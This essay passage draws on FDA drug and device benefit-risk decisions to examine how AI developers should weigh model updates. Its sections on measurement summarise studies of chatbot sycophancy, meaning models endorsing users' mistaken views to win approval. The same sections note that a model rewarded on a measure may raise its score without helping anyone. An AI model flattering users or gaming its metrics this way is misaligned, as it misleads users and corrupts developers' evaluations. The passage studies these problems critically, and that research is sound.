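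In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials because an interim analysis predicted failure. Later that year it announced that, with more data, EMERGE had succeeded. Patients on the high dose had worsened by 1.35 points on a dementia scale, 22% less than the 1.74 points for those on placebo. ENGAGE found no significant difference. Across both trials, brain scans showed swelling in 35% of the high-dose patients, and about a quarter of these cases caused symptoms.

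In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether it was reasonable to treat the EMERGE trial as the primary evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain, according to *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease* (Dunn, 2021), a letter to the committee's chair from Billy Dunn, who headed the FDA's neuroscience office. Tristan Massie, an FDA statistician, saw "no compelling, substantial evidence" of an effect, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. The advisers did not vote on whether amyloid was a good surrogate. Dunn had told them that the agency wasn't using it as one, according to BioSpace's *Aducanumab Saga Continues as FDA Committee Members Resign Over Approval*. Seven months later, the FDA approved the drug using amyloid as a surrogate, and three of the advisers resigned.

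The FDA gave Biogen nine years to complete a confirmatory trial of whether aducanumab helped patients. Several large hospital systems declined to offer the drug, and Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, would pay for it only within approved studies. Biogen (2024) eventually announced that it would drop the drug and end the trial, for reasons unrelated to safety or efficacy, so the trial never established whether the drug helped patients.

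This case is less clear than CAST. In ENGAGE the drug removed about as much amyloid as in EMERGE without slowing the disease, and Heidebrink and Paulson take such results as grounds for doubting that amyloid scans can stand in for clinical benefit. But lecanemab also removes amyloid, and it did slow decline. Heidebrink and Paulson also mention an argument that amyloid may have to fall very far, and patients may have to wait some time, before any benefit appears. So the surrogate may turn out to be partly valid. In 2021, though, the FDA had direct measurements of clinical benefit from two large trials. Those measurements conflicted, and the FDA relied instead on the surrogate, which had improved in both trials. An AI developer could similarly rely on uniformly good user ratings when its tests of whether a model helps people gave mixed results.

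### What AI developers measure

Benchmark scores, thumbs-up rates and preferences in A/B tests are all surrogates for helping the user, some closer than others. If a programmer needs a function that passes certain tests, a benchmark that runs the model's code against similar tests measures nearly what the programmer wants. A thumbs-up for advice about a quarrel is a much weaker surrogate, because the user usually clicks it before finding out how well the advice works.

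Satisfaction may be a benefit in itself. The FDA counts how patients feel as a direct outcome and accepts their own reports of it. If someone talks to a chatbot for company or amusement, enjoying the conversation is arguably the whole point. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who valued ChatGPT's validation as a kind of therapy. But someone who asks whether a business plan is sound wants to know about the plan, and feeling good about the answer doesn't meet that need. Even a real improvement can be too brief to matter much. According to the trade publication Pharmaceutical Technology, the FDA's guidance on accelerated approval discusses a short-term benefit in a chronic disease that would have to last longer to be meaningful to patients. In that case, the short-term benefit is only a predictor of a lasting one.

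Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared several of these measures on one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They created four versions by changing its standing instructions. One put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, one was supportive but could still gently raise concerns, and one agreed with users even when that made it less accurate. They ran all four through benchmarks and had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one version each.

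| Version | Correct on general knowledge | Correct after repeated pushback from the user | Satisfaction compared with the accuracy-first version (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53% | 81.9% | – |
| Default | 54% | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Supportive | 54% | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Agreement first | 54% | 8.7% | +0.52 |

A developer who looked only at general knowledge would think the four versions were interchangeable. The satisfaction scores are misleading, because people were least satisfied with the version that best withstood pressure. However, the satisfaction and accuracy scores come from different conversations, and people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone rather than its disagreement.

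### How people rate sycophantic answers

The best-known experiments on this preference are by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first posted in October 2025 and published in *Science* in March 2026. They began by testing 11 leading models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also used posts from a Reddit forum in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and the community decided that they had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

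Three experiments with 2,405 participants followed. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Afterward, those who had talked to the sycophantic model were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic answers about 9% to 15% higher. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more inclined to use it again.

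Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. Their non-sycophantic answers disapproved of the user, so participants may have disliked criticism more than they enjoyed flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral model and still found a preference for the sycophantic one. They had 500 people talk briefly with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic model received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

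Harm was harder to find when the sycophantic model was compared with a neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic model did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less. So part of the effect in the *Science* experiments may have arisen because the disapproving model made people more apologetic. Naveed and Fain also found little harm. In their second study, 198 people revised emails using a model's feedback, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between the four versions, though the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

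In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) set a harder task, asking 24 novices to fix faulty machine-learning programs with the help of two chatbots, one built to endorse their misconceptions and the other to correct them. The novices did significantly worse with the sycophantic chatbot, but they rated both as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference. The study is small and its sycophantic chatbot was deliberately extreme. Still, its participants had specific false beliefs that kept them from solving the problem, whereas someone writing an email to complain about noisy neighbours may hold no false belief that matters. The evidence that people like sycophantic answers is considerably stronger than the evidence that a typical one harms them.

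### When a harm raises the measured benefit

The preference alone is enough to cause problems for a benefit-risk assessment, because when users rate a chatbot, a harm can directly raise the measured benefit. Brain swelling caused by lecanemab doesn't improve anyone's score on a dementia scale, so FDA reviewers can enter the slower decline and the swelling in separate rows. Drug trials can still have a similar problem. A side effect can tip patients off that they are taking the real drug, which may raise their hopes and lead them to report feeling better, but researchers know about this flaw and try to prevent it.

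A simple model shows the consequences. Let the change in users' ratings be

Δ*R* = Δ*H* + *k*Δ*S*

where Δ*H* is the change in how much the model really helps, Δ*S* is the change in sycophancy, and *k* is how strongly users reward sycophancy. Say *k* is 0.5. One update improves real help by 4 points and leaves sycophancy alone, so its ratings rise by 4. Another improves real help by 1 point and increases sycophancy by 8, so its ratings rise by 5. The A/B test favours the second update. A bigger A/B test would favour it with more confidence, because more users give a more precise estimate of Δ*R* but say nothing about its two parts.

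The FDA accepts more risk when a drug or device offers a larger benefit. If an AI developer does the same but measures benefit by user ratings, extra sycophancy increases the harm and, by raising the ratings, also increases the amount of harm the developer thinks is justified.

Users probably don't reward sycophancy without limit. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, the two versions with sycophantic instructions scored no higher than the default, which was already fairly sycophantic. A developer who followed the ratings might therefore stop near the default's level of sycophancy. But users did not significantly penalise the version that put agreement first, so the ratings would have given the developer no reason to hold it back.

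Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, question whether preference training makes models sycophantic. They tested three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from ordinary text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models are fairly small, and the result may not carry over to the thumbs-up reward in the GPT-4o update. Even if it does, a company that uses preferences to choose between two finished versions can still choose the more sycophantic one, wherever the sycophancy came from.

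### Measuring outcomes instead of reactions

A developer could try to separate help from flattery by measuring whether the user's problem was solved, or by asking for a rating weeks later. Measuring the outcome works well for some uses. In the debugging experiment, researchers checked how well the repaired programs performed and found a difference between the two chatbots that the novices hadn't noticed. Outcomes can also count in a model's favour. The emails in Naveed and Fain's study were equally good, which is some reason not to worry much about sycophancy in that task.

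Waiting a few weeks to collect ratings does not necessarily make them a better measure of benefit. In their longest experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues divided 1,364 people into four groups, three using different kinds of model and one using none. Those with a model had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic model consistently found the conversations more helpful and increasingly felt that it understood them. A developer who asked for ratings in the third week would have drawn the same conclusion as on the first day. But these users were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral model. The gap was small, and the researchers found no difference in emotional well-being, intellectual humility or time spent with other people.

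Late ratings also miss harms that users never recognise. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that they might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users rated such conversations above the baseline. Ratings fell below the baseline when users had acted on the chatbot's words and regretted it, but not when they had adopted false beliefs. Most users who acted on such beliefs continued to hold them. A user who still believes in a nonexistent conspiracy a month later will presumably still be grateful to the chatbot for confirming it.

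It is often unclear which outcome of personal advice to measure. The CAST investigators could count deaths, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to repair a relationship. But some relationships aren't worth repairing, and an intention to apologise is itself a surrogate for any good the apology might do.

A developer could also treat quick measures the way the FDA treats blood pressure, by running a slow study of outcomes, finding which quick measure predicts them, and using that measure for later updates. This would be better than trusting thumbs-up ratings without such a study. However, the FDA's reliance on blood pressure rests on evidence from many different drugs, and a measure for chatbots would have to keep working across updates that change a model in different ways. Training makes this harder, because a model rewarded for scoring well on the measure may learn to raise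 its score in ways that don't help anyone.

Another option, modeled on accelerated approval, is to release the update based on its ratings and confirm the benefit afterwards. A confirmatory study lasting a few weeks is far more practical than one like Biogen's, which had nine years to finish. But a company that updates its model several times a year may replace the version before the results arrive, and then it has little reason to finish the study. Most chatbot users also need early access less urgently than the patients accelerated approval is meant for.

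In the meantime, a developer can at least test an update for sycophancy before interpreting its user ratings. If ratings have risen and sycophancy has not, the higher ratings are some evidence that the update helps people. If both have risen, the developer can't tell how much of the increase in ratings comes from flattery, and needs evidence from outcomes before counting it as a benefit.

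## How much harm a benefit is worth

A developer that has measured a real benefit and a real harm still has to decide whether the benefit justifies the harm. The two are usually in different units, so analysts can't simply subtract surgical complications from weight loss, or confident errors from correct answers. Instead, they count how many people (or answers) each effect involves and state how many benefits make up for one harm. The counts come from trial results, but the number of benefits that make up for one harm is a value judgment, which the FDA has sometimes asked patients to make.

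### From percentages to people

The Maestro system is a surgical implant for obesity that sends electrical pulses to the vagus nerve, which links the brain and the stomach, so that patients eat less. Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM* reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence. In the main trial, researchers randomly assigned 162 people to the working device and 77 to a sham version, and counselled both groups on diet and exercise. After a year, 52.5% of the device group had lost at least a fifth of their excess weight, compared with 32.5% of the sham group. In the device group, 3.7% had serious adverse events related to the device, its implantation or the therapy, compared with nobody in the sham group.

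The *absolute difference* is the rate with the product minus the rate without it. The *number needed to treat* is 1 divided by the absolute difference in benefit, and the *number needed to harm* is 1 divided by the absolute difference in harm:

- benefit: 52.5% − 32.5% = 20 percentage points, so the number needed to treat is 1/0.20 = 5
- harm: 3.7% − 0% = 3.7 percentage points, so the number needed to harm is 1/0.037 = 27

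On average, surgeons have to implant the device in 5 people for one more person to lose that much weight, and one in every 27 recipients has a serious adverse event because of it. Effects can seem much larger in relative terms. The device raised the chance of success by 20 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 62%, and a harm that goes from one case in a million to two has doubled. For outcomes that either happen or don't, the FDA suggests that drug companies report both the absolute and the relative effect.

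These numbers depend on what the analyst counts. If success means losing a quarter of the excess weight instead of a fifth, the success rates are 38.3% with the working implant and 23.4% with the sham, and the number needed to treat rises to 7. If the harms include serious events from the surgery in general, the rate is 8.6% and the number needed to harm falls to 12. For heartburn, which affected 24% of people with the working implant and 4% of those with the sham, the number needed to harm is 5. An effect measured as an average, such as lecanemab's 0.45 points on a dementia scale, has no number needed to treat until someone chooses a cut-off for success.

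Estimates from small trials are also imprecise. The 3.7% comes from six affected patients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4% to 7.9%, so the number needed to harm could be anywhere from about 13 to 71.

### The break-even weight

To combine the two counts, let *w* be the number of benefits that one harm cancels out. The weighted net benefit is then

net benefit = Δ*B* − *w* × Δ*H*

where Δ*B* is the absolute difference in benefit and Δ*H* the absolute difference in harm. The net benefit is zero when *w* equals Δ*B*/Δ*H*, which is also the number needed to harm divided by the number needed to treat. This is the break-even weight. For the Maestro it is 20/3.7, or about 5.4. Someone who thinks a serious adverse event is three times as bad as the weight loss is good should favour the device, and someone who thinks it is ten times as bad should not.

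Including the general surgical events lowers the break-even weight to 2.3, which looks much less favourable, though six of the nine patients with those events had nausea. Using one weight for all "serious adverse events" means counting nausea as equally bad as a malfunctioning implant, so it helps to calculate a separate figure for each kind of harm when the trial is large enough.

The break-even weight is useful because people rarely know their exact weight but can often tell whether it is above or below a threshold. Two reviewers with weights of 1 and 5 disagree considerably about how bad the complications are, but both would approve the Maestro using the narrower count of harms.

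Multi-criteria decision analysis extends the same sum to many effects. Analysts list the effects that matter, convert each result to a common scale (say, 0 for the worst plausible result and 100 for the best), multiply it by a weight and add everything up. The weight has to reflect both how serious the effect is and the distance between its best and worst results. Death is worse than nausea, but if two drugs differ by one death in ten million patients and by nausea in half of patients, nausea may deserve the larger weight. Holmes, Plumpton and colleagues (2018), in *Patient‐Focused Drug Development Methods for Benefit–Risk Assessments*, used clinical trial results and weights from patients' choices to rank epilepsy drugs by a single score.

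The FDA's own table has no total, and the agency uses weighted totals only to inform its judgment. Its 2023 guidance says they may help with complex trade-offs or large uncertainties. But a weighted total can't make up for a trial that failed to test whether doctors could manage a risk. It is also only as good as its data and assumptions, which reviewers must be able to check. The agency recommends specifying the analysis in advance to reduce bias, since a company that had already seen the results could choose weights that favoured its drug. The FDA's device guidance notes that the right weights may also change once a device is no longer the only treatment available.

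A defender of formulas can answer that officials use weights whether or not they write them down. Anyone who approves the Maestro on the figures above has in effect judged a serious adverse event to be less than 5.4 times as bad as the weight loss is good. Publishing the break-even weight seems a reasonable compromise, because critics can see how heavily they would have to weigh a serious adverse event to reject the product, and officials don't have to claim that any particular weight is correct.

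### What patients would accept

Patient preference information is evidence, from formal studies, of which benefit-risk trade-offs patients would accept. Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015), in *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making*, describe the first study designed to quantify these preferences for the FDA's device centre. They surveyed 540 American adults with a body mass index of 30 or more, the usual threshold for obesity, about hypothetical weight-loss devices.

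The study used a discrete-choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between products that differ in several respects at once. To take an invented question, device A might bring a 10% weight loss lasting five years with a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and device B a 20% loss lasting equally long with a risk of 1 in 1,000. A single answer reveals little, but answers to many such questions let researchers estimate how much each feature contributes to a device's appeal. In a common version of the method, each device gets a score *U*, and the probability that someone chooses A over B is

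*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*U*A − *U*B))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. Suppose the answers imply that each percentage point of weight loss adds 0.1 to a device's score and each 1-in-10,000 risk of death subtracts 0.5. A 10% weight loss then adds 1.0, so the highest risk of death these respondents would accept for it is 2 in 10,000, which subtracts 1.0.

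Ho and colleagues built a tool that estimates either the highest risk of death a patient would tolerate for a given weight loss or the smallest weight loss that would justify a given risk. For a device with a 0.01% risk of death, a risk-tolerant patient would require a loss of about 10% of total body weight lasting five years. The break-even weight is then 10,000, meaning that such a patient treats one death as equal to 10,000 weight losses of that size. More cautious patients would want a larger loss for the same risk. The researchers recorded these differences so that the FDA could approve effective devices for the people willing to accept the risks.

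The FDA approved the Maestro in January 2015 even though it had missed both of its effectiveness targets. The first was for recipients to lose at least 10 percentage points more of their excess weight than the sham group, but the average difference was 8.5. The second was for at least 55% of recipients to lose a fifth of their excess weight and at least 45% to lose a quarter, but only 52.5% and 38.3% did. In its announcement, reproduced by Drug Discovery and Development, the agency said it had considered the trial, its advisory panel's recommendations and the preference survey, which had shown that "a group of patients" would accept the device's risks for the weight loss they could expect.

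RTI International, whose business unit RTI Health Solutions conducted the survey with the FDA, says this was the first time a patient preference study had affected the approval of a new device. It is hard to tell how much the study affected the decision, because a majority of the panel had already supported approval in June 2014. According to The Hospitalist, panelists pointed out that the device had met its safety target and helped some people lose weight.

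The survey's example is also a poor match for the trial. Patients in the trial had an average BMI of 40.9, and the researchers defined excess weight as anything above a BMI of 25. By a rough conversion, those with the working device lost 9.5% of their total body weight in a year, close to the 10% in the survey's example. But the sham group lost about 6%, so the device added only about 3%. The trial followed patients for 18 months, not the five years in the survey's example. Nobody died, but only 157 people received the working device. Even if the true risk of death were 1%, a hundred times the risk in the survey's example, a trial of that size would have about a one in five chance of recording no deaths.

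A preference study therefore supplies weights but can't supply missing evidence about the effects. The FDA's drug guidance states that preference information would not overcome a lack of substantial evidence of effectiveness. The agency considers such information most useful when the risks are large or uncertain, when patients' views vary considerably, or when patients and health professionals are likely to disagree about which benefits matter most. It wants studies to have a plan fixed in advance and a broad, representative sample.

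Regulators still use these studies sparingly. *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process* reports that preference information had been used in only five completed FDA device decisions by 2020, partly because companies were unsure how to design a suitable study. According to *Design, Conduct, and Use of Patient Preference Studies*, European regulators don't often receive these studies and have no systematic way of considering them. Researchers continue to produce them, though, and in *Preferences for Attachment Devices for Individuals with Lower-Limb Loss*, Wilson, Garibaldi and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of experiment to inform FDA decisions about artificial limbs.

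### Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon

A similar calculation is possible for two models that Google released to selected users four weeks apart in autumn 2026. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), a report by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives Carbon 59 points on the firm's Intelligence Index, nine more than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. The index combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and knowledge. On one of them, AA-Omniscience, accuracy rose from 48% for Argon to 58% for Carbon, but the "hallucination rate" also rose, from 4% to 11%.

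Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines that rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals, rather than among all responses. It measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it should have admitted that it didn't know. The number of wrong answers per 100 questions is this rate times the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which is 4% of 52 for Argon and 11% of 42 for Carbon.

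| Per 100 questions | Argon | Carbon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48 | 58 | +10 |
| Wrong | 2.1 | 4.6 | +2.5 |
| Partly answered or declined | 49.9 | 37.4 | −12.5 |

Carbon gives one more correct answer than Argon for every 10 questions and one more wrong answer for every 39. These differences, about 10 and 2.5 percentage points, balance out if a confident error does about 4 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The published percentages are rounded, so the break-even weight could be anywhere from about 3 to 5. For answering factual questions, Carbon is the better model if a confident error does as much harm as two correct answers do good, but Argon is better if the error does as much harm as ten.

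Put another way, Carbon gave about 12.5 more answers per 100 questions than Argon, and on balance about 80% of these additional answers were correct. Accepting them makes sense only for someone who would rather have an answer with an 80% chance of being right than no answer. Most people would for a quiz, but if the question were about the dose of a medicine, most would probably prefer the model to say that it didn't know. Leaving partial answers aside, about 4% of all the answers Argon gave were wrong, compared with 7% of Carbon's.

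The two models can be compared fairly only if they were given the same test under the same conditions. Artificial Analysis ran both at the "high" reasoning setting, since a model that reasons for longer may answer differently. It had also recently revised the test to remove questions that had become too easy. On the older version, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15%. Comparing those figures with Carbon's newer ones would make Carbon appear better on both measures, with no trade-off. The large change in Argon's hallucination rate also suggests that the break-even weight depends heavily on the questions, which may be quite different from those a chatbot's users ask.

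Artificial Analysis already builds weights into its published scores. AA-Omniscience's net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, a weight of 1, and Carbon leads 54 to 46 on that score. In the overall index, accuracy on this test counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Carbon therefore gained 1 index point for its extra accuracy and lost 0.35 for its extra guessing, a loss already included in the nine-point lead.

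The penalty is so small that it could hardly have changed the result. If Carbon had given a wrong answer to every question it didn't get right, and its other results had stayed the same, its index score would have been about 4.5 points lower, still about 4.5 points above Argon's. Such a small penalty may be acceptable in an index meant to summarise a model's general ability, but a developer that used the index to decide on releases would be adopting weights that nobody had chosen for that purpose. The FDA's reluctance to base its decisions on a total score looks sensible here.

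A developer may also be able to improve the trade-off, as a drug company sometimes can by lowering the dose. It could try to train the new model to decline more of the questions it would answer with low confidence. How much that would help depends on how well the model's confidence predicts whether its answers are correct. If it doesn't predict this at all, declining more questions would remove about four correct answers for each error avoided, and the break-even weight wouldn't change.

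### Whose weights should count

The FDA calls patients "experts in the experience of their disease", and AI users have a comparable claim to set the weights when they receive both the benefit and the harm. A programmer, for example, knows best how much time a wrong answer wastes. But users will disagree with one another, and the result can depend on how the developer combines their views. Suppose nine in ten users give a confident error a weight of 2, while the tenth, who asks about medicines, gives it a weight of 50. Most users would be better off with Carbon. But the average weight is 6.8, which is above the break-even weight of 4, so across all users Carbon would do more harm than good.

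Medicine partly solves this problem by letting patients refuse treatment. The FDA approved the Maestro partly because some patients would accept its risks, and more cautious patients lost nothing because they could decline the operation. An update that replaces the default model gives cautious users no such choice. A developer can restore that choice by keeping the older model available or offering a setting that makes the new one decline more often, though the people with the most to lose from an error may not know to use either option.

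Some of the harm falls on people who never used the chatbot. A manager may repeat an invented figure to colleagues, or a husband who asks for advice about a quarrel with his wife may act on a flattering reply. The FDA considers people other than the patient when it reviews opioids, and also when it reviews vaccines and other products against communicable diseases, because infections can spread. In the Gemini example, a user who gives an error a weight of 2 would choose Carbon. But if the same error also harms someone else by as much as three correct answers are worth, its total weight is 5 and Argon is the better choice. A survey of users alone would miss the harm to others, so a developer should also ask members of the public how they weigh errors that reach them through other people.

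The developer knows things that neither group does, such as how often the model makes mistakes across millions of conversations. That is a reason to trust its estimates of Δ*B* and Δ*H*, but not its choice of *w*. The company earns money from a more capable model while its users bear most of the harm from errors, so the *w* it chooses is likely to be too low. Device law counts only benefits to health, not the manufacturer's revenue. An AI company could likewise exclude growth in usage unless it has evidence that the extra use helps people.

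### Harms that users don't recognise

People in the obesity survey knew what weight loss and death were, and the questions told them the odds. Someone who tries two versions of a chatbot has to discover the odds from experience, and will get them wrong if some of the harm goes unnoticed. If users notice only a share *d* of the additional errors and take the rest for correct answers, the net benefit appears to be

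Δ*B* + (1 − *d*)Δ*H* − *w* × *d* × Δ*H*

The middle term adds unnoticed errors to the benefit, much as flattery can raise user ratings. A user who gives an error a weight of 6 and notices one error in four is worse off with Carbon, by the equivalent of about 5 correct answers per 100 questions (10 − 6 × 2.5). But in the user's experience, Carbon seems to give 11.9 more correct answers and only 0.6 more wrong ones, a net gain of about 8. Although the user's weight is reasonable, a developer who inferred it from the user's choice between the two models would get it wrong.

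A survey can describe the harm to users, which avoids the problem of asking them to detect it. Patients can't feel most of the brain swelling that lecanemab causes either, but researchers can count cases from scans in trials and ask patients how much of it they would accept. An AI developer could likewise tell people that a new version gives 10 more correct answers and 2.5 more confident errors per 100 questions, and ask which version they would want for homework, legal questions or health questions.

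Sycophancy is harder to describe in this way. A developer can count how often a model endorses a mistaken opinion, but survey respondents need to know how often such a reply leads someone to leave a job or stop a treatment, and researchers don't yet know that. Respondents may also assume that flattery works only on other people. Asking people who already use a sycophantic model is no better, because by then the model has influenced the preferences that the developer wants to use to judge it. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, such users increasingly felt that the model understood them.

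A developer could first study how often additional sycophancy leads to bad decisions, then present the results in a survey of people who have not used the new version. Without that study, the survey would mainly measure how people feel about the word "flattery", and the developer should not treat their answers as consent to the harm.

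## Accepting a known serious harm under conditions

A break-even weight applies to a choice between releasing a product and keeping it off the market. The FDA can often also change who uses the product and how, which alters both the benefit and the harm. A drug that would injure too many people if every patient with a disease took it may still be worth approving for patients who have tried everything else or whose doctors test their blood every week.

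### From the label to restricted distribution

The mildest tool is the label, the prescribing information that comes with every drug. The FDA can use it to narrow the indication, for example to patients whom other drugs have not helped. A *contraindication* is a statement that certain people should not take the drug because the danger to them clearly outweighs any possible benefit. A *boxed warning* presents the most serious risks in a frame at the top. The label is mainly for doctors, but the FDA can also require a *Medication Guide* for patients, a plain-language leaflet that comes with the drug.

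All of these tools only inform people. American doctors may prescribe a drug outside its indication, and patients may ignore the leaflet. The FDA can go further and require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety programme beyond labelling, but by law only if it determines that the programme is necessary to ensure that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The strictest programmes include "elements to assure safe use", which restrict supply. For instance, only enrolled doctors may prescribe the drug, and pharmacies may dispense it only after a satisfactory test result. The company must also assess the programme regularly. In a July 2026 letter, the FDA required Sandoz, which sells a version of the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab, to submit an assessment every October.

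The FDA prefers to see precautions tested before it relies on them. In its 2023 guidance, it recommends that companies build these precautions into clinical trials, using only measures that doctors could realistically follow after approval. It lists monitoring plans untested in a trial among the uncertainties that can affect its decision.

### Clozapine

Clozapine treats schizophrenia, but it can also cause agranulocytosis, or severe neutropenia. Patients with this condition lose nearly all of the white blood cells that fight bacteria, so an infection can kill them. In Finland in 1975, 13 patients developed agranulocytosis and 8 of them died. Many countries then restricted the drug, and its American developer stopped studying it for a time. Some countries, including the United States, let selected patients keep taking it with frequent blood counts.

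*Clozapine for the Treatment-Resistant Schizophrenic* (Kane, Honigfeld and colleagues, 1988) reports a trial of clozapine in hospital patients who had gone through at least three unsuccessful courses of treatment in five years. The researchers recruited 319 patients and first gave them haloperidol, a standard drug, for six weeks to confirm that they were treatment-resistant. Fewer than 2% responded. The researchers then randomly assigned 268 patients to six weeks of clozapine or chlorpromazine, an older antipsychotic, without telling patients or staff which. By criteria set in advance, 30% of the clozapine group responded, compared with 4% of the chlorpromazine group.

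The number needed to treat is therefore about 4. American experience up to then suggested that about 2% of patients would develop agranulocytosis within a year, a number needed to harm of about 50. The break-even weight is 26/2, so benefit and harm balance if one case of agranulocytosis counts as much as 13 responses to the drug. The 2% estimate was imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.2% to 4%. All ten Americans who had developed the condition had recovered. Clozapine adds much less for patients who already do well on older drugs, so the same 2% risk would be harder to justify for them.

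None of the trial's patients developed agranulocytosis, but this is only slightly reassuring because most cases occur between the 6th and 18th weeks of treatment. Kane and colleagues designed the trial with this in mind. Six weeks was long enough to find out whether the drug helped a patient, and only those who had clearly benefited kept taking it during the most dangerous period.

The FDA approved clozapine in 1989 with a boxed warning and compulsory blood tests. Patients received the drug only if their weekly white blood cell count was satisfactory, a rule known as "no blood, no drug". *Effects of the clozapine national registry system on incidence of deaths* compared the first five years with projections from studies done before the drug went on sale. There were 382 cases of agranulocytosis, compared with 995 expected, and 12 deaths, compared with 149 expected.

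The lower number of cases may only mean that the earlier estimates were too high. *The time has come for revising the rules of clozapine blood monitoring* (Verdoux, Bittner and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of almost 450,000 users in which agranulocytosis was as common before monitoring began in 1990 as afterwards. The tests more plausibly saved lives by revealing the condition before an infection took hold. About 3% of the American cases were fatal, compared with the 15% researchers had expected and 8 out of 13 cases in Finland. Nobody ran a control group without blood tests, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

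The tests also discouraged treatment. Verdoux and colleagues report that countries with stricter monitoring use less clozapine but don't have less agranulocytosis. About a third of people with schizophrenia are resistant to other drugs, and only a minority of them receive clozapine. Some patients also had to stop unnecessarily. Most European countries required patients to stop after a mild drop in white cells, though three quarters of such drops never become severe. Many people of African or Caribbean descent have naturally low counts, and the FDA had adjusted its cut-off to allow for this, but European regulators had not.

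Keeping patients off clozapine can also be fatal, because the drug appears to reduce suicide. In *Relaxation of Japan's clozapine monitoring system is urgently needed*, de Leon, Kikuchi and Yasui‐Furukori (2026) estimate that treating another 10,000 Japanese patients might prevent 400 suicides and cause one death from agranulocytosis, or three at American death rates. They assume that 5% of these patients would otherwise die by suicide and that clozapine would prevent 80% of those deaths. The second assumption looks optimistic, since patients on clozapine also see medical staff more often, which may itself prevent suicides. But even if the drug prevented only 8% of those deaths, it would save 40 people. A more serious problem is that the low death rates from agranulocytosis come from patients whose blood was tested regularly, and they might rise if doctors stopped testing.

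In November 2024, FDA advisers voted 14 to 1 that reporting blood counts through the clozapine REMS, which dated from 2015, was no longer necessary for safe use. According to Healio (2024), they voted the same way on the programme's training requirement. The FDA's *Information on Clozapine* (2025) announced on February 24, 2025 that the agency no longer expected anyone to take part, and the programme formally ended on June 13. The danger remained, but the FDA (2025) explained that doctors now understood it far better than in 1989, and that patients and caregivers had described how the programme could make the drug harder to get. The agency kept the boxed warning, added a new Medication Guide and still recommends the blood tests.

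### Natalizumab

Natalizumab (Tysabri) keeps immune cells out of the brain, where they do damage in people with multiple sclerosis. In a two-year trial of 942 patients, it reduced relapses by 68% and the progression of lasting disability by 42% compared with placebo, according to *MRI outcomes in a placebo-controlled trial of natalizumab in relapsing MS* (2007). The FDA approved it in November 2004, when about 1,100 patients with the disease had taken it for at least a year.

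Within weeks, the company reported the first cases of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables people. Jones and Katz describe their FDA division's response in *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*. There were three cases, two of them fatal, and sales and trials stopped in February 2005. The company re-examined its trial patients and found no other cases. *Natalizumab treatment for multiple sclerosis* puts the rate in the trials at 1 per 1,000 patients after an average of 18 monthly doses, with a confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000.

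Nobody could predict who would get PML, and it had no treatment. Before a meeting of outside advisers in March 2006, FDA staff wrote that it was "unclear for which patients the risk-benefit profile would be acceptable", as Psychiatric Times reported. The 12 advisers voted unanimously to bring the drug back, although 5 opposed its use as a first treatment. The FDA agreed on June 5 but acknowledged that more patients would die, according to FDAnews (2006).

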